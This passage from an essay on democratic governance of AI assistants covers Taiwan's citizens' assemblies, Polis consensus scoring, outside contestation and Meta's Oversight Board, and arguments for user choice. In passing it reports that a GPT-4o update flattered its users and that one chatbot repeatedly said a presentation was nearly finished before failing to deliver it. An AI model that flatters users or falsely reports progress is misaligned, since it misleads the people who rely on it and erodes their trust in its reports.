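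Deliberation should not get all the credit for what the anti-fraud law achieved. Taiwan had passed a separate law on election deepfakes in 2023, but Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, found that nobody had reported a case through its official procedure in three years. Under that law, a candidate must ask the police to examine a recording and can demand its removal only if the police confirm that it is fake. Under the anti-fraud law, suspicion is enough to demand removal. This difference in design probably explains the laws' different results better than whether the public had discussed them beforehand.

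Taiwan's assembly also dealt with an easy case for autonomy. A fake Jensen Huang selling investments is manipulation under any definition, and hardly anyone defends it. Eighty-five per cent agreement on scams is weak evidence that citizens could agree on how far an honest assistant may influence someone's opinion about a forest.

### What Tang and Landemore propose

Tang wants to apply the same approach to AI generally. In the Senate testimony, Tang argues that affected people should help set the rules "before systems harden into infrastructure", because changing a system is much harder once schools and employers depend on it. Tang also calls for a right to contest decisions, with appeals that lead to a correction, compensation, a change of policy or the system's removal. Tang evidently sees deliberation as adding to legal rights rather than replacing them.

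According to Tang, Taiwan's digital ministry now holds an assembly for every category of AI risk and invites people harmed by that kind of system. A general lottery might pick only one or two people who had lost money to a deepfake. Inviting them directly brings in more experience of the problem but makes the assembly somewhat less representative.

In the July talk, Tang adds that governments should commit in advance to refuse certain measures even if the public demands them, as in a popular vote to censor everything online. The idea comes from Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast before he heard the sirens. Such limits matter for autonomy because an assembly worried about manipulation could easily recommend restricting what adults may read or ask.

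The most ambitious proposal, Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), concerns the speed of AI development. It compares AI companies and governments to hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Each hunter would rather share the stag, but will chase a hare if they suspect the others are about to leave. Similarly, each company might prefer a slower and safer race but fear that its rivals will not slow down. Outside evaluators can check whether a company is keeping its word, but Landemore and Tang doubt that rivals will trust evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk limits. They therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the companies and national governments.

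Landemore's own plan would start faster, with AI companies using their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do. Smaller groups would then discuss the results online, and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global one. The resulting principles would resemble the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces directly but which governments face some consequences for ignoring. Landemore concedes that models may distort what people tell them, and that only public authorities can give the later assemblies official standing, funding and a commitment to act.

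Most of this remains a proposal. No assembly in 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly addressed how AI assistants influence people's beliefs and values. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to bring community assemblies into international AI governance, was still designing its assembly model in September 2026. Earlier Canadian assemblies on democratic expression came fairly close to the subject. They recommended a regulator for digital services, an ombudsperson and more transparency about algorithmic decisions, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

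### How Polis finds common ground

A mini-public gives a few hundred people time to think. Polis, an open-source online tool that Tang has long promoted, lets far more people take part but requires much less of them. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's.

Polis arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Few people vote on every statement, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which participants differ most, and plots each person as a point on a map. People who vote alike appear close together, and a clustering algorithm divides the participants into opinion groups.

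The next step is to find statements that all the groups tend to support. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* sets out the score. For each group g, let A be the number who agreed with a statement and V the number who voted on it, including those who passed:

score = product over all groups of (A_g + 1) / (V_g + 2)

Each fraction estimates the chance that a random member of the group would agree. The added 1 and 2 set this estimate to one half when nobody in the group has voted, and keep one or two early votes from counting too much. For example, if two people vote and both agree, the estimate is 3/4 rather than 1.

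Suppose 100 people in the resident's town vote on rules for AI assistants, and Polis finds one group of 80 and another of 20.

| Statement | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants should reveal when a company has paid for a recommendation | 60 agree | 15 agree | 75% | 61/82 × 16/22 = 0.54 |
| Assistants should never discuss politics | 78 agree | 2 agree | 80% | 79/82 × 3/22 = 0.13 |

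A simple majority vote would rank the ban on politics first, but Polis ranks it far lower because the smaller group rejects it. Even unanimous support from the larger group would raise its score only to 0.135. Tang describes the effect as making overlap between groups go viral instead of outrage.

The result depends heavily on how the algorithm divides people into groups. If it had put all 100 people in one group, the ban would have won by 0.79 to 0.75. A statement that three-quarters of every group supports scores about 0.56 with two groups but only 0.24 with five, so scores from different conversations are not comparable. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) points out that the mapping method was not designed for yes-or-no data and doubts that the clustering method is a sound choice for supporting deliberation. A pass also lowers a statement's score as much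 as a disagreement does, though someone who passes may not have understood the statement.

Nearly everyone would agree that "AI should be safe", but that agreement doesn't help anyone write a rule. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (2026) argues that a useful measure of consensus should focus on approval in the parts of a discussion that matter most, since the most widely approved statements may be less relevant. Some critics go further and argue that searching for consensus can hide the people it excludes.

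Polis works better for preparing a discussion than for replacing one. In December 2024 the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan used it for a consultation on regulating AI. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that 104 people voted online and fell into five opinion groups, and that the results helped guide a 44-person workshop in Taipei three days later. The workshop's participants were not chosen by lot, so their views may not have represented those of the Taiwanese public. Austria has used Polis to connect its citizens' climate council with the wider public, and Dutch ministries have been developing their own version of the tool since 2023, according to *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026).

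### Cost, competence and mandate

Mini-publics take money and time, but they need not take more of either for a larger population. A truly random sample of 447 people has a margin of error of about five percentage points, whether it represents a country or a continent. By Tang's account, the Taiwanese participants deliberated for five hours, which comes to about 2,200 hours across all 447 of them. That is a little more than one full-time job for a year, not counting the organisers' work. This is a small amount of work for a national law, but a lot to repeat for every change to a model rulebook. The developer might also release a new version before an assembly had reported on the last one. Assemblies therefore suit basic rules that last for years, such as whether assistants may argue for moral positions unasked.

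Doubts about citizens' competence are harder to dismiss. After the videos, the handbook and an afternoon of discussion, the Taiwanese participants got on average only half a question more right on a quiz. Nobody should ask them to choose the strength of a training penalty. But *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) argues that defining the proper role of assemblies requires separating tasks that people often lump together as AI governance. Citizens could decide that an assistant should not try to change users' political views, and engineers could work out how to test whether it does. Courts similarly let juries hear expert testimony without asking them to do the laboratory work.

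The roles of the assembly and the experts are not always easy to separate. An assembly might demand an assistant that has no influence on anyone's views, which is impossible because any answer has some framing. Members will learn this only if the experts explain it well, which gives the experts considerable power over the result. Letting members call their own witnesses reduces the problem but makes the process longer and more expensive.

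The most serious objection is that the assembly has no mandate from the public. Nobody elected the 447 participants, and the other 23 million people in Taiwan did not take part. If the wider public still thinks as the participants did beforehand, about 83 per cent want platforms to disclose their algorithms, compared with only 56 per cent of the assembly after its discussion. A legislator has to choose between what people think and what they might think after five hours of discussion. Deliberative democrats prefer the informed view, but voters may reply that they never agreed to have strangers' revised opinions replace their own.

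One answer is to have the assembly make recommendations and leave the decision to people with a mandate. Taiwan's legislature passed the anti-fraud law in the ordinary way. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended legalising abortion, and 66 per cent of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. This answers the objection well where a legislature or voters make the final decision. It doesn't help with a global assembly, which has no global legislature to report to, or with a company that can ignore the advice.

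Landemore accepts that a quick consultation run through chatbots would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. The history is right, but women won that correction by organising, marching and going to prison, mostly against the wishes of the people who were already included.

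## The view that outside challenge and divided power matter more

Campaigners for women's votes had no seats in parliament, so they had to apply pressure from outside. Some critics of AI governance conclude from such cases that being invited to take part does little for people who cannot also oppose the result, because whoever invites them can ignore their advice or ask only about harmless matters. These critics put more trust in groups that can challenge a company or agency without its permission, and in dividing power so that no single person or body can dismiss a challenge.

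A right of appeal helps an applicant challenge a particular refusal, but proponents of this view are concerned with rules and products that affect many people, often too slightly for any one of them to complain.

### Editors and adversaries

Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which supports the case for legal rights, also supports this view. If people are unfree whenever someone could interfere with them at will, citizens need some control over their government, however kind it is. Elections provide only part of that control, because a majority can choose a government that neglects everyone else. In *Democracy, Electoral and Contestatory* (2000), Pettit compares citizens to authors and editors. Voters are together the indirect authors of the laws, but citizens should also be able to act as editors by challenging particular laws and decisions before courts, ombudsmen and similar bodies. Editors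 have no veto, since that would let anyone block anything, but they are entitled to an impartial hearing.

Outside challenge matters most when everyone shares an interest but only a few people face a threat to it. All users have an interest in not being manipulated, for example, but an assistant's safeguards might fail mainly in languages that were rare in its training data. A survey of all users would barely show the problem, so speakers of those languages need some way to make the developer address it.

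The political theorist Chantal Mouffe makes a more radical criticism of deliberative democrats, who hope that discussion will bring people closer to agreement. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999), she argues that people's values conflict too deeply for this, and that reaching a consensus "entails some form of exclusion". She thinks democratic politics should instead turn enemies into adversaries, who keep opposing each other but accept each other's right to do so.

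The town council called the mini-public to set rules for its planning assistant. Asked whether the assistant should ever argue for or against a development, the 50 members might all agree that it should present both sides. But a resident who wants the council to keep its human planning officers and have no assistant has nowhere to say so, and the unanimous report will make it look as though the town has accepted the assistant.

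Mouffe's argument does not prove much as a general claim, because every decision excludes something. Taiwan's agreement on deepfake advertisements, for example, excluded the scammers, which is uncontroversial. The argument is more useful as a reason to check who was absent when a particular consensus was reached and which options the organisers left out.

### What a company controls when it consults the public

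*Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) applies these ideas to AI companies, which have consulted the public in two main ways. One is to add up people's preferences, by polling them or comparing users' reactions to different answers. This shows what most people want, which can be bad for everyone else.

Quadratic voting, a method popular with technologists, is meant to help by measuring how strongly people feel. Each participant has a budget of credits, and casting n votes on a question uses n² credits. Suppose 80 people want to stop assistants from discussing politics and 20 strongly object. If each objector spends 25 credits on five votes and each supporter spends one credit on one vote, the objectors win by 100 to 80. But if the supporters care enough to spend four credits each, they win by 160 to 100. Cohen and Suzor point out that the method gives a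 minority no protection against a majority that also feels strongly.

The other way is to host a discussion. Meta has piloted citizens' assemblies, and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for Claude. Cohen and Suzor see two risks in such exercises. The first is that a general-purpose model has no fixed public, because people keep finding new uses for it. For example, an assembly that discusses a model's use as a homework assistant has no mandate to speak for bereaved people who later confide in the model.

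The second risk is that the company sets the agenda. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with people who build AI systems, which suggest that companies tend to hold quick consultations on narrow points and seldom ask the public what they should build. The company also decides afterwards which recommendations are feasible. Even a sincere team with a release date will naturally ask about matters it still has time to change.

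A company can also consult groups and then leave their objections out of its own account. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, says it and its partners urged Meta not to treat the word "Zionist" as a proxy for hateful conduct. Meta adopted the policy, and SMEX complains that the company's 2024 report celebrated it as though nobody had objected.

Public bodies have some of the same faults. Taiwan's ministry chose the topic of its assembly and ended up with far too many graduates. But a company that profits from the product under discussion has a stronger motive to exclude inconvenient options. Cohen and Suzor would keep these consultations, but they argue that people also need to be able to challenge a company from outside, which requires the capability to organise, a separation of powers, and independent sources of information.

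### The capability to organise

By pooling money and expertise, people can challenge a company that none of them could afford to fight alone. Yet most appeal procedures deal with people one at a time, and collective lawsuits face other obstacles. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court rejected a claim against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users because the court would have had to assess each person's loss separately. Groups without a legal route depend on personal contacts or public scandal, and companies give more attention to groups that bring in revenue.

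Cohen and Suzor discuss data cooperatives as one possible design. Suppose 10,000 residents authorise a cooperative to negotiate over their chat records. A developer loses little if one resident refuses to let it train on their conversations, but it might accept conditions to obtain all 10,000 residents' records. The cooperative could demand, for example, that the developer not reward its model for keeping people talking. Cohen and Suzor would also let members sue the developer themselves if the cooperative failed to enforce the agreement.

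Even 10,000 people have little bargaining power against a company with hundreds of millions of users, so a law would probably have to make developers negotiate. Australia and Canada have passed such laws for news publishers and digital platforms. Cohen and Suzor call these laws a flawed precedent. Meta responded to the Canadian law by removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada, and a developer could likewise decide it did not need the cooperative's data.

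Groups can also have a formal role in regulation. The AI Act created an Advisory Forum with members from academia, civil society and industry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that on 16 November the members elected one co-chair to represent non-commercial views and another to represent commercial ones. This fits Cohen and Suzor's advice to make the chairs of such bodies contestable, so that industry does not dominate by habit. However, the forum can only advise, and the Commission appoints its members, whereas Cohen and Suzor think access should not depend purely on invitation.

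Unlikely allies have begun to organise outside formal bodies. The signatories of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America and the Institute for Family Studies. A coalition this broad is hard to dismiss as partisan, though the declaration does not oblige any company to reply.

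Cohen and Suzor recommend many channels for outside challenge because pressure through one can reinforce another. Their example is robodebt, an Australian scheme that used automated and often wrong calculations to demand money from people who had received benefits. Complaints, a social media campaign, a whistle-blower, press coverage, a class action, an ombudsman and several Senate inquiries all helped expose it, and a Royal Commission followed. Even so, the government used the method for about four years.

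### Dividing power inside and around a company

A challenge is more effective if someone with authority can act on it. Cohen and Suzor therefore want auditors, engineers with professional duties, suppliers, government customers and other partly independent people and bodies to check one another.

They contrast this with giving one body a single drastic power. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but staff threatened to resign, investors objected, and Altman was back within days. The board did not give the people affected clear reasons for the dismissal, so the decision looked arbitrary. Ethics boards have been weaker still. Google dissolved one in 2019 after employees objected to some of its members. In 2022 most of the ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned because the company had not consulted it about plans for Taser-carrying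 drones in schools.

The pharmaceutical industry offers a better model. If a production manager wants to overrule an adverse finding by quality control, the chief executive must sign off on the decision. Under the same rule, the expert testers who doubted OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have put their doubts in writing, and Sam Altman, as chief executive, would have had to sign the decision to release it anyway. Perhaps he would have signed, since the doubts were vague and the measurements looked good, but outsiders would later have had a document to ask about. The testers would need protection from dismissal. Cohen and Suzor suggest the model of data protection officers, whom the GDPR protects from being dismissed for doing their job.

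### Meta's Oversight Board

Handing disputes to a separate adjudicator also divides power. The best-known example is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* describes three kinds of ruling. Standard decisions examine a case in depth, summary decisions cover cases where Meta has already reversed its decision, and expedited decisions respond to urgent events. Meta must carry out all of them. The Board also recommends policy changes, which Meta has promised to reply to but has not promised to adopt.

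The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) states that the Board had made 317 recommendations since 2021, and that Meta had carried out, begun or claimed to be doing already 74 per cent of them. The figure is hard to interpret because a recommendation to do what Meta was already doing changes nothing. Some recommendations did lead to real changes. For example, Meta began labelling AI-made content, which gives users information without restricting what anyone may post. Meta also reports publicly on its progress. Turner's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2026), the fifteenth in the series, covers 326 recommendations that Meta had responded to.

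The Board is weakest when Meta changes direction. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States and rely on notes written by users. The Board criticised the announcement as hasty three months later, after the decision had been made. InnovationAus reported that Meta would respond to the Board's recommendations within 60 days, and that a co-chair still considered the company committed to the Board. According to Dawn's December 2025 report *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*, Meta funds the Board, and the Board acknowledged "moments when hoped-for impact did not materialize".

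*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on the legal scholar Evelyn Douek to argue that this dependence limits the Board's independence, its access to data and its ability to get its decisions carried out. Abiri wants any such adjudicator to have a jurisdiction that the company cannot choose and a guaranteed right to see the relevant records. Even then, a fair adjudicator would improve how a company uses its power but would not explain why the company should have that power.

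An adjudicator for AI assistants would also need binding powers that the Board lacks. When the Board finds that Meta wrongly removed a post, Meta has to put it back. If an adjudicator found that an assistant had wrongly nudged the resident towards supporting the housing development, there would be nothing to put back, and correcting that one conversation would not help the next person. The developer would have to change a rule, a test or the model's training. The Board can only recommend changes of that kind, and Meta is free to reject its recommendations.

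### Independent information

Outside challenge does not work if the company is the only source of facts about its product, because companies can steer scrutiny by choosing what to publish. Cohen and Suzor cite evidence that the contents of platforms' political advertising archives influenced what journalists covered during elections.

Their most promising design for assistants is public incident reporting, in which users contribute examples to a database that the company does not control. Volunteers for the Australian Ad Observatory already donate the advertisements they see online. A similar project for assistants could detect influence that no individual could notice.

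Suppose an assistant puts the case for new homes first in 60 per cent of its answers about local developments. If ten residents compared one answer each, they would typically find six that did so, but an assistant with no leaning would produce six or more out of ten 38 per cent of the time. With 400 conversations, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so researchers could clearly detect the leaning. However, people are more likely to donate answers they dislike, so researchers would also have to put standard questions to the assistant themselves.

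Cohen and Suzor also argue that auditors should not sell other services to the companies they audit, and that outsiders should be able to request information in the public interest, as researchers can from large platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can alert the EU's AI Office to systemic risks, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains. The panel gives regulators advice from outside the companies, but it does not give campaigners the data to make their own case.

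### How public review would work

Public review requires a developer to answer outside criticism. The developer or agency publishes its system's rules or test results, takes comments and replies to them. American federal agencies have made most of their rules this way since 1946, and a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant objection.

Suppose an AI developer wants to let its assistant volunteer opinions on local planning. Under Abiri's proposals, it would already have a plain-language rulebook, with numbered versions and a log of every change. It would announce the new rule in advance and briefly state its reasons. A conservation group might respond with the 400 donated conversations and argue that the assistant already leans towards development. The developer would have to answer by correcting the leaning, explaining why it is acceptable or disputing the evidence.

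The duty is to answer each substantial point, however many people make it. If 4,000 comments arrive and 3,700 are copies of one letter, the developer can answer that letter once. This gives the procedure some protection against floods of AI-written comments, which would overwhelm any process that counted them.

After the rule takes effect, people could appeal against particular outcomes or petition for an amendment. Abiri wants a public register that lists appeals, their results and any resulting rule changes. If the register showed 900 complaints about unwanted opinions and no amendments, journalists and regulators would know what to investigate. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their rulebooks, so outsiders can criticise them, but they have no right to a response.

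The same procedure could apply to tests. An outsider who saw OpenAI's list of tests before the GPT-4o update might have noticed that none of them measured sycophancy, a problem researchers had already described. The procedure would cause delay, which matters when a fault is already affecting millions of people. A sensible version would let developers fix urgent faults immediately and hold the review afterwards, as American agencies may do when they have good cause.

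Abiri's aim is legitimacy, which he defines as people's belief that those in power hold it rightfully. This differs from protecting autonomy and can conflict with it. Abiri cites a study in China in which respondents considered policies, even censorship of online speech, more legitimate when the government had put them into legal form. A tidy rulebook and a change log could likewise increase users' trust in an assistant that misleads them. Abiri recognises this danger and warns against consultations that are only ceremony. Consultations are more than ceremony only if comments and appeals sometimes lead to changes, so the register matters more than the rulebook's presentation.

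### What the European Commission's advisers recommend

On 16 November 2026 two groups that advise the Commission, one on science and the other on ethics, issued a joint statement on AI. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" and that Europe must be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them. They would let lower-risk uses advance quickly, but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. They also want incident reporting and efforts to learn from near misses, and they list human agency among the things that regulation must always protect.

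The advisers' case for independent evaluation supports Cohen and Suzor's third condition, but the advisers are also concerned about Europe's dependence on foreign technology. An evaluation office in Brussels could end that dependence without telling the public anything. Outside groups would benefit only if the office published its results and let others question its methods.

DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by an American non-profit, asks whose agency the advisers mean. It imagines a housing clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants and has 40 minutes to check 200 names, or 12 seconds each. The clerk can move any name but cannot see what the ranking left out, and nothing applicants tell the clerk is in a form the tool can use. The clerk formally provides human oversight, but this may do little for the person who needs a home. A tenants'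 union with access to the rankings could probably do more for the applicants than a second clerk.

### The deliberative democrats' reply

Deliberative democrats accept that companies can misuse consultation, but they object that open contests favour people who are already organised. Suppose a rule on AI assistants would cost one company €1 million and be worth €150 to each of 10,000 residents. Together the residents have more at stake, at €1.5 million, but the company will hire a lawyer and few residents will give up a weekend for €150. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument about interest groups in 1965. Cheap AI-written letters do little to weaken it, since the company can send them too.

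A lottery avoids the problem by giving a seat to someone who would never have joined a campaign. Cohen and Suzor acknowledge that people differ in how well they can organise, and think the remedy is to fund weaker groups and make coordination visible. They also cite Yu-Shan Tseng's research on vTaiwan and the online platform Decide Madrid, where well-connected citizens exploited the rules. But anyone could join those platforms, so the finding is evidence against open participation, not selection by lot.

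Deliberative democrats also object that contestation can stop things without replacing them. Cohen and Suzor themselves describe the separation of powers as a brake. In the forest example, a residents' association could delay the new homes in court for years. The people who would have lived in them could not object, because most of them live elsewhere and do not know they would have moved there. Similarly, campaigners could force a developer to withdraw an assistant's advice on medicines or debt, and the people who relied on it would have no campaign of their own.

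Pettit's comparison of contestation to editing suggests how the two approaches fit together, since an editor needs a text to work on. An assembly could draft the basic rules for assistants, and outside groups could challenge the rules or how they are applied. Abiri proposes much the same. Mini-publics would help write the rules, and the body adopting them would have to accept the mini-publics' proposals or justify departing from them. The disagreement is then mostly about which to build first. Contestation can begin without a company's cooperation, whereas an assembly may achieve nothing if no one has promised to respond to it.

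But successfully challenging a powerful company does not always protect autonomy. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users protested and quickly got the older model back, though it flattered them more than GPT-5 did. This example does not settle whether anyone should have stopped them from having it.

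## The view that people should be left to choose

OpenAI retired GPT-4o for good in 2026. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (Bye and Kuhlmann, 2026) cites an estimate that this affected 800,000 users. Many protested that they had known they were talking to an AI and that the conversations had mattered to them. Critics took the protests as further evidence of unhealthy attachment.

Liberals worry about this response because treating people's objections as symptoms leaves them no way to object. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrain adults to prevent harm to others, but not for their own good. By this principle, adults may choose their own AI advisers, including flattering ones, unless someone can justify stopping them. Sceptics reach a similar conclusion without Mill's principle, because they doubt that regulators would choose better. Both groups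 can accept that AI influence may be harmful.

### Deferring to a better source

People get most of their beliefs from others, and it would be foolish to do otherwise. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the "track-record" argument for deferring completely. If a source is reliably more accurate than you are, you will be right most often by adopting its answers and setting your own reasons aside.

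Suppose the resident answers 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions about the forest correctly, the assistant answers 90 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the assistant will be right on 27 of those. A resident who sides with the assistant in half of the disagreements will get 80 per cent right overall, compared with 90 per cent for one who always defers.

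Lange nevertheless rejects complete deference, partly because AI systems give few signs when they are failing, and people who have dropped their own reasons have nothing to check the answer against. He thinks users should defer by default, except when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user knows something the system probably did not consider. The last exception covers a resident who saw a rare newt in the forest last week. In the example, overriding the assistant improves accuracy as long as more than half of the overrides are right.

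Someone who defers in this way is exercising autonomy, since they have reasons for trusting the adviser and would notice some reasons to stop. But an adviser can build a track record only on questions whose answers someone can check, such as whether newts live in the forest. No survey can establish whether newts matter more than homes, so the argument supports deferring on facts much more strongly than deferring on values.

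Liberals also warn against defining manipulation too broadly. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that we often believe what someone tells us without consciously reasoning about it, and that this is unlikely to count as manipulation. A regulator who condemned every influence that bypasses deliberation would therefore condemn ordinary trust. Shielding people even from rational persuasion would treat them as unfit to hear an argument.

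### The power to decide what adults may hear

On this view, government control is the greater threat because a government can penalise a developer until it changes the answers its assistant gives everyone, whereas a chatbot that misleads a user cannot penalise them or stop them from leaving. The *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) from FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, warns that without constitutional protection for AI output, the state would have "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives the example of a law that forbids chatbots from recognising more than two genders.

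In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) bases the legal case on the listener's rights. In 1965 the US Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office withheld communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court held that having to ask the government for the material was too great a burden. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that the addressees won on the basis of their own rights, although the foreign governments that sent the material had doubtful claims to free speech. Likewise, a chatbot's lack of rights would not settle whether its users have a right to hear it.

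Barthold also relies on a 1959 case about a Los Angeles bookseller. The Court held that the city could not hold him responsible for the contents of every book in his shop, because he would then stock fewer books and the public would have less to read. Similarly, a developer liable for every harmful sentence would make its assistant refuse many useful requests.

American courts have not decided whether this reasoning covers chatbots. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida was "not prepared to hold" that a companion chatbot's output was speech, and the parties settled in January 2026 before an appeals court could rule.

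The worry about imposed values applies to assemblies and companies as well as governments. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes a hypothetical model whose rules forbid it to write an email in gender-sensitive language. The user can still write the email by hand, but the model has imposed other people's values on them, whether a company or a mini-public wrote the rule.

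However, Barthold's argument protects AI companies better than it protects their users. He treats a developer's choice of training data and guardrails as editorial judgment, like a newspaper's, which the state may not override. On this view, a developer may change what hundreds of millions of people hear, and they have no constitutional complaint against it. *Digital Domination* (2025) traces this gap in protection to Isaiah Berlin's "negative liberty", which defines freedom as the absence of interference. Pettit rejects this definition, and his own account of freedom supports the case for legal rights.

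### Restrictions as interventions in thought

In an August 2026 paper, Bye and Kuhlmann extend the objection from limits on what people may hear to limits on how they may think. They discuss measures against anthropomorphism, the habit of treating non-human things as human. For example, developers remind users to take breaks, discourage emotional reliance and switch sensitive conversations to a different model. China now prohibits companies from engineering emotional dependence, and some platforms there have removed their companion features.

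The paper starts from the presumption that adults are competent to interpret their own experience. It adds the "extended mind" thesis, which holds that a notebook someone constantly relies on can function as part of their thinking. A long conversation with an assistant might do the same. Some autistic users say they think better with a chatbot because they don't have to read faces or guess at implied meanings. Bye and Kuhlmann conclude that cutting off such a conversation intervenes in a person's cognition, even if the assistant only supports that cognition. They say that whoever does so should state what the intervention is, justify it, and provide for consent or challenge.

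They also object that institutions count the harm of failing to protect people but not the harm of restricting them needlessly. Suppose 1,000 people have very long conversations with an assistant, of whom 20 are becoming harmfully dependent and 300 do their best thinking that way. A limit on everyone is worthwhile only if a case of dependence is more than 15 times as bad as the loss to one of the 300. If the developer could target the limit so that it reached 15 of the dependent users and only 30 of the 300, the threshold would fall to two. The blanket limit might still be right, since severe dependence can ruin a life, but someone has to weigh that harm against the loss to the other users.

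Bye and Kuhlmann suspect that researchers underestimate people's need for long conversations because they see few of them. Warnings make people reluctant to admit to these conversations, and product design makes them difficult to have.

Requiring individual consent for every change to a tool people think with would prevent companies from updating even a word processor. The paper's proposals are more moderate. Developers would keep a public register of changes that affect conversations, explain the evidence for them, and let users challenge restrictions on their own use. Bye and Kuhlmann describe their argument as procedural rather than anti-regulatory, and say companies should not use it to excuse products designed to make people dependent. They present no new data on how many people the restrictions help or hurt.

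### What daily users say they gain

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) provides some evidence on the benefits. The study followed 51 daily chatbot users (18 in New York, 19 in Singapore and 14 in Berlin) between April and July 2025. Google funded it and employs several of the researchers. The main participants recorded video diaries about three experiences with AI, then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes and offices. Twelve gave a second interview.

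People most often reported feeling more able to shape their own lives. A father in Singapore said he had learned enough about autism services to judge whether his son's clinicians were any good. These perceived gains often outweighed serious errors. An American business owner's chatbot promised her an investor presentation, repeatedly said it was nearly finished, and then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it, partly because she credited it with helping her escape a religious cult.

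The study cannot show that AI made these people more capable. It had no comparison group, and because it recruited daily users, it left out people who had tried chatbots and given up. Beacock and colleagues accept that some gains may be illusory or may weaken people's abilities later. Participants worried about this too. One had to stop himself asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. Few felt better able to influence government or the labour market.

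Still, the findings are evidence against the view that users are naive and need protection. Most participants were sceptical about AI's effects on society and knew that it made mistakes. A regulator who restricted their use of AI would be taking away something they valued after some thought, and would need better evidence than the fact that they relied on it.

### Safeguards that leave the choice with the user

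People who take this view can still support rules that help users choose. For example, the law could require companies to disclose who pays for their assistants' recommendations, which would be more useful to the widower than another reminder that his companion is software. But they disagree about compulsory messages. Foster (2026) reports in *NetChoice Sues New York* that NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, sued the state in November over a law that makes websites display government-written warnings. EFF, a digital rights group, takes a milder position and accepts chatbot regulation that is suitably tailored to the harm.

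Users could also control more of the settings. Bye and Kuhlmann want them to decide what an assistant remembers and how a conversation ends. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), which proposes higher standards for AI advice, leaves open how much "friction" is best, meaning how often an assistant should slow its user down. Users could set that level for themselves too.

General law would deal with the worst conduct. In 2025 a Georgia judge applied ordinary defamation law when ChatGPT falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement, and ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host could not show fault. Fraud law already covers scammers who use a fake Jensen Huang to sell investments, so stopping them does not require a special ban on manipulative AI. But fraud usually requires someone to deceive knowingly, so it fits a scammer much better than a developer whose model learned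 to flatter.

Competition could do more, if users can leave easily. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove that people can sometimes do nearly as well with several biased assistants as with one perfectly aligned one. Their main condition is that the user's interests, u, must be roughly a weighted sum of the providers' interests, U₁ to Uₖ, with no negative weights:

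u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c

Suppose a resident is deciding whether to support new homes, and a builder sponsors one assistant while a conservation charity sponsors another. Both sponsors want the resident to decide well, but the builder also gains if the resident supports the homes, and the charity gains equally if the resident opposes them. These biases cancel, so the average of the sponsors' interests matches the resident's own.

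Suppose both assistants are withholding a survey of the forest. Revealing it would benefit the resident by two points and turn them against the homes, which would gain the charity three points and lose the builder three. Overall, the builder would lose one point (2 − 3) and the charity would gain five (2 + 3), so the charity's assistant reveals the survey and the resident chooses that assistant. Because the weights are never negative, anything that benefits the resident must benefit at least one provider, which then has a reason to offer it.

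The guarantee fails if every provider has the same bias. For example, if both sponsors profit from keeping the resident talking, averaging their interests does not remove that motive. The proof also assumes that users have fixed interests and can correctly judge which assistant serves them best.

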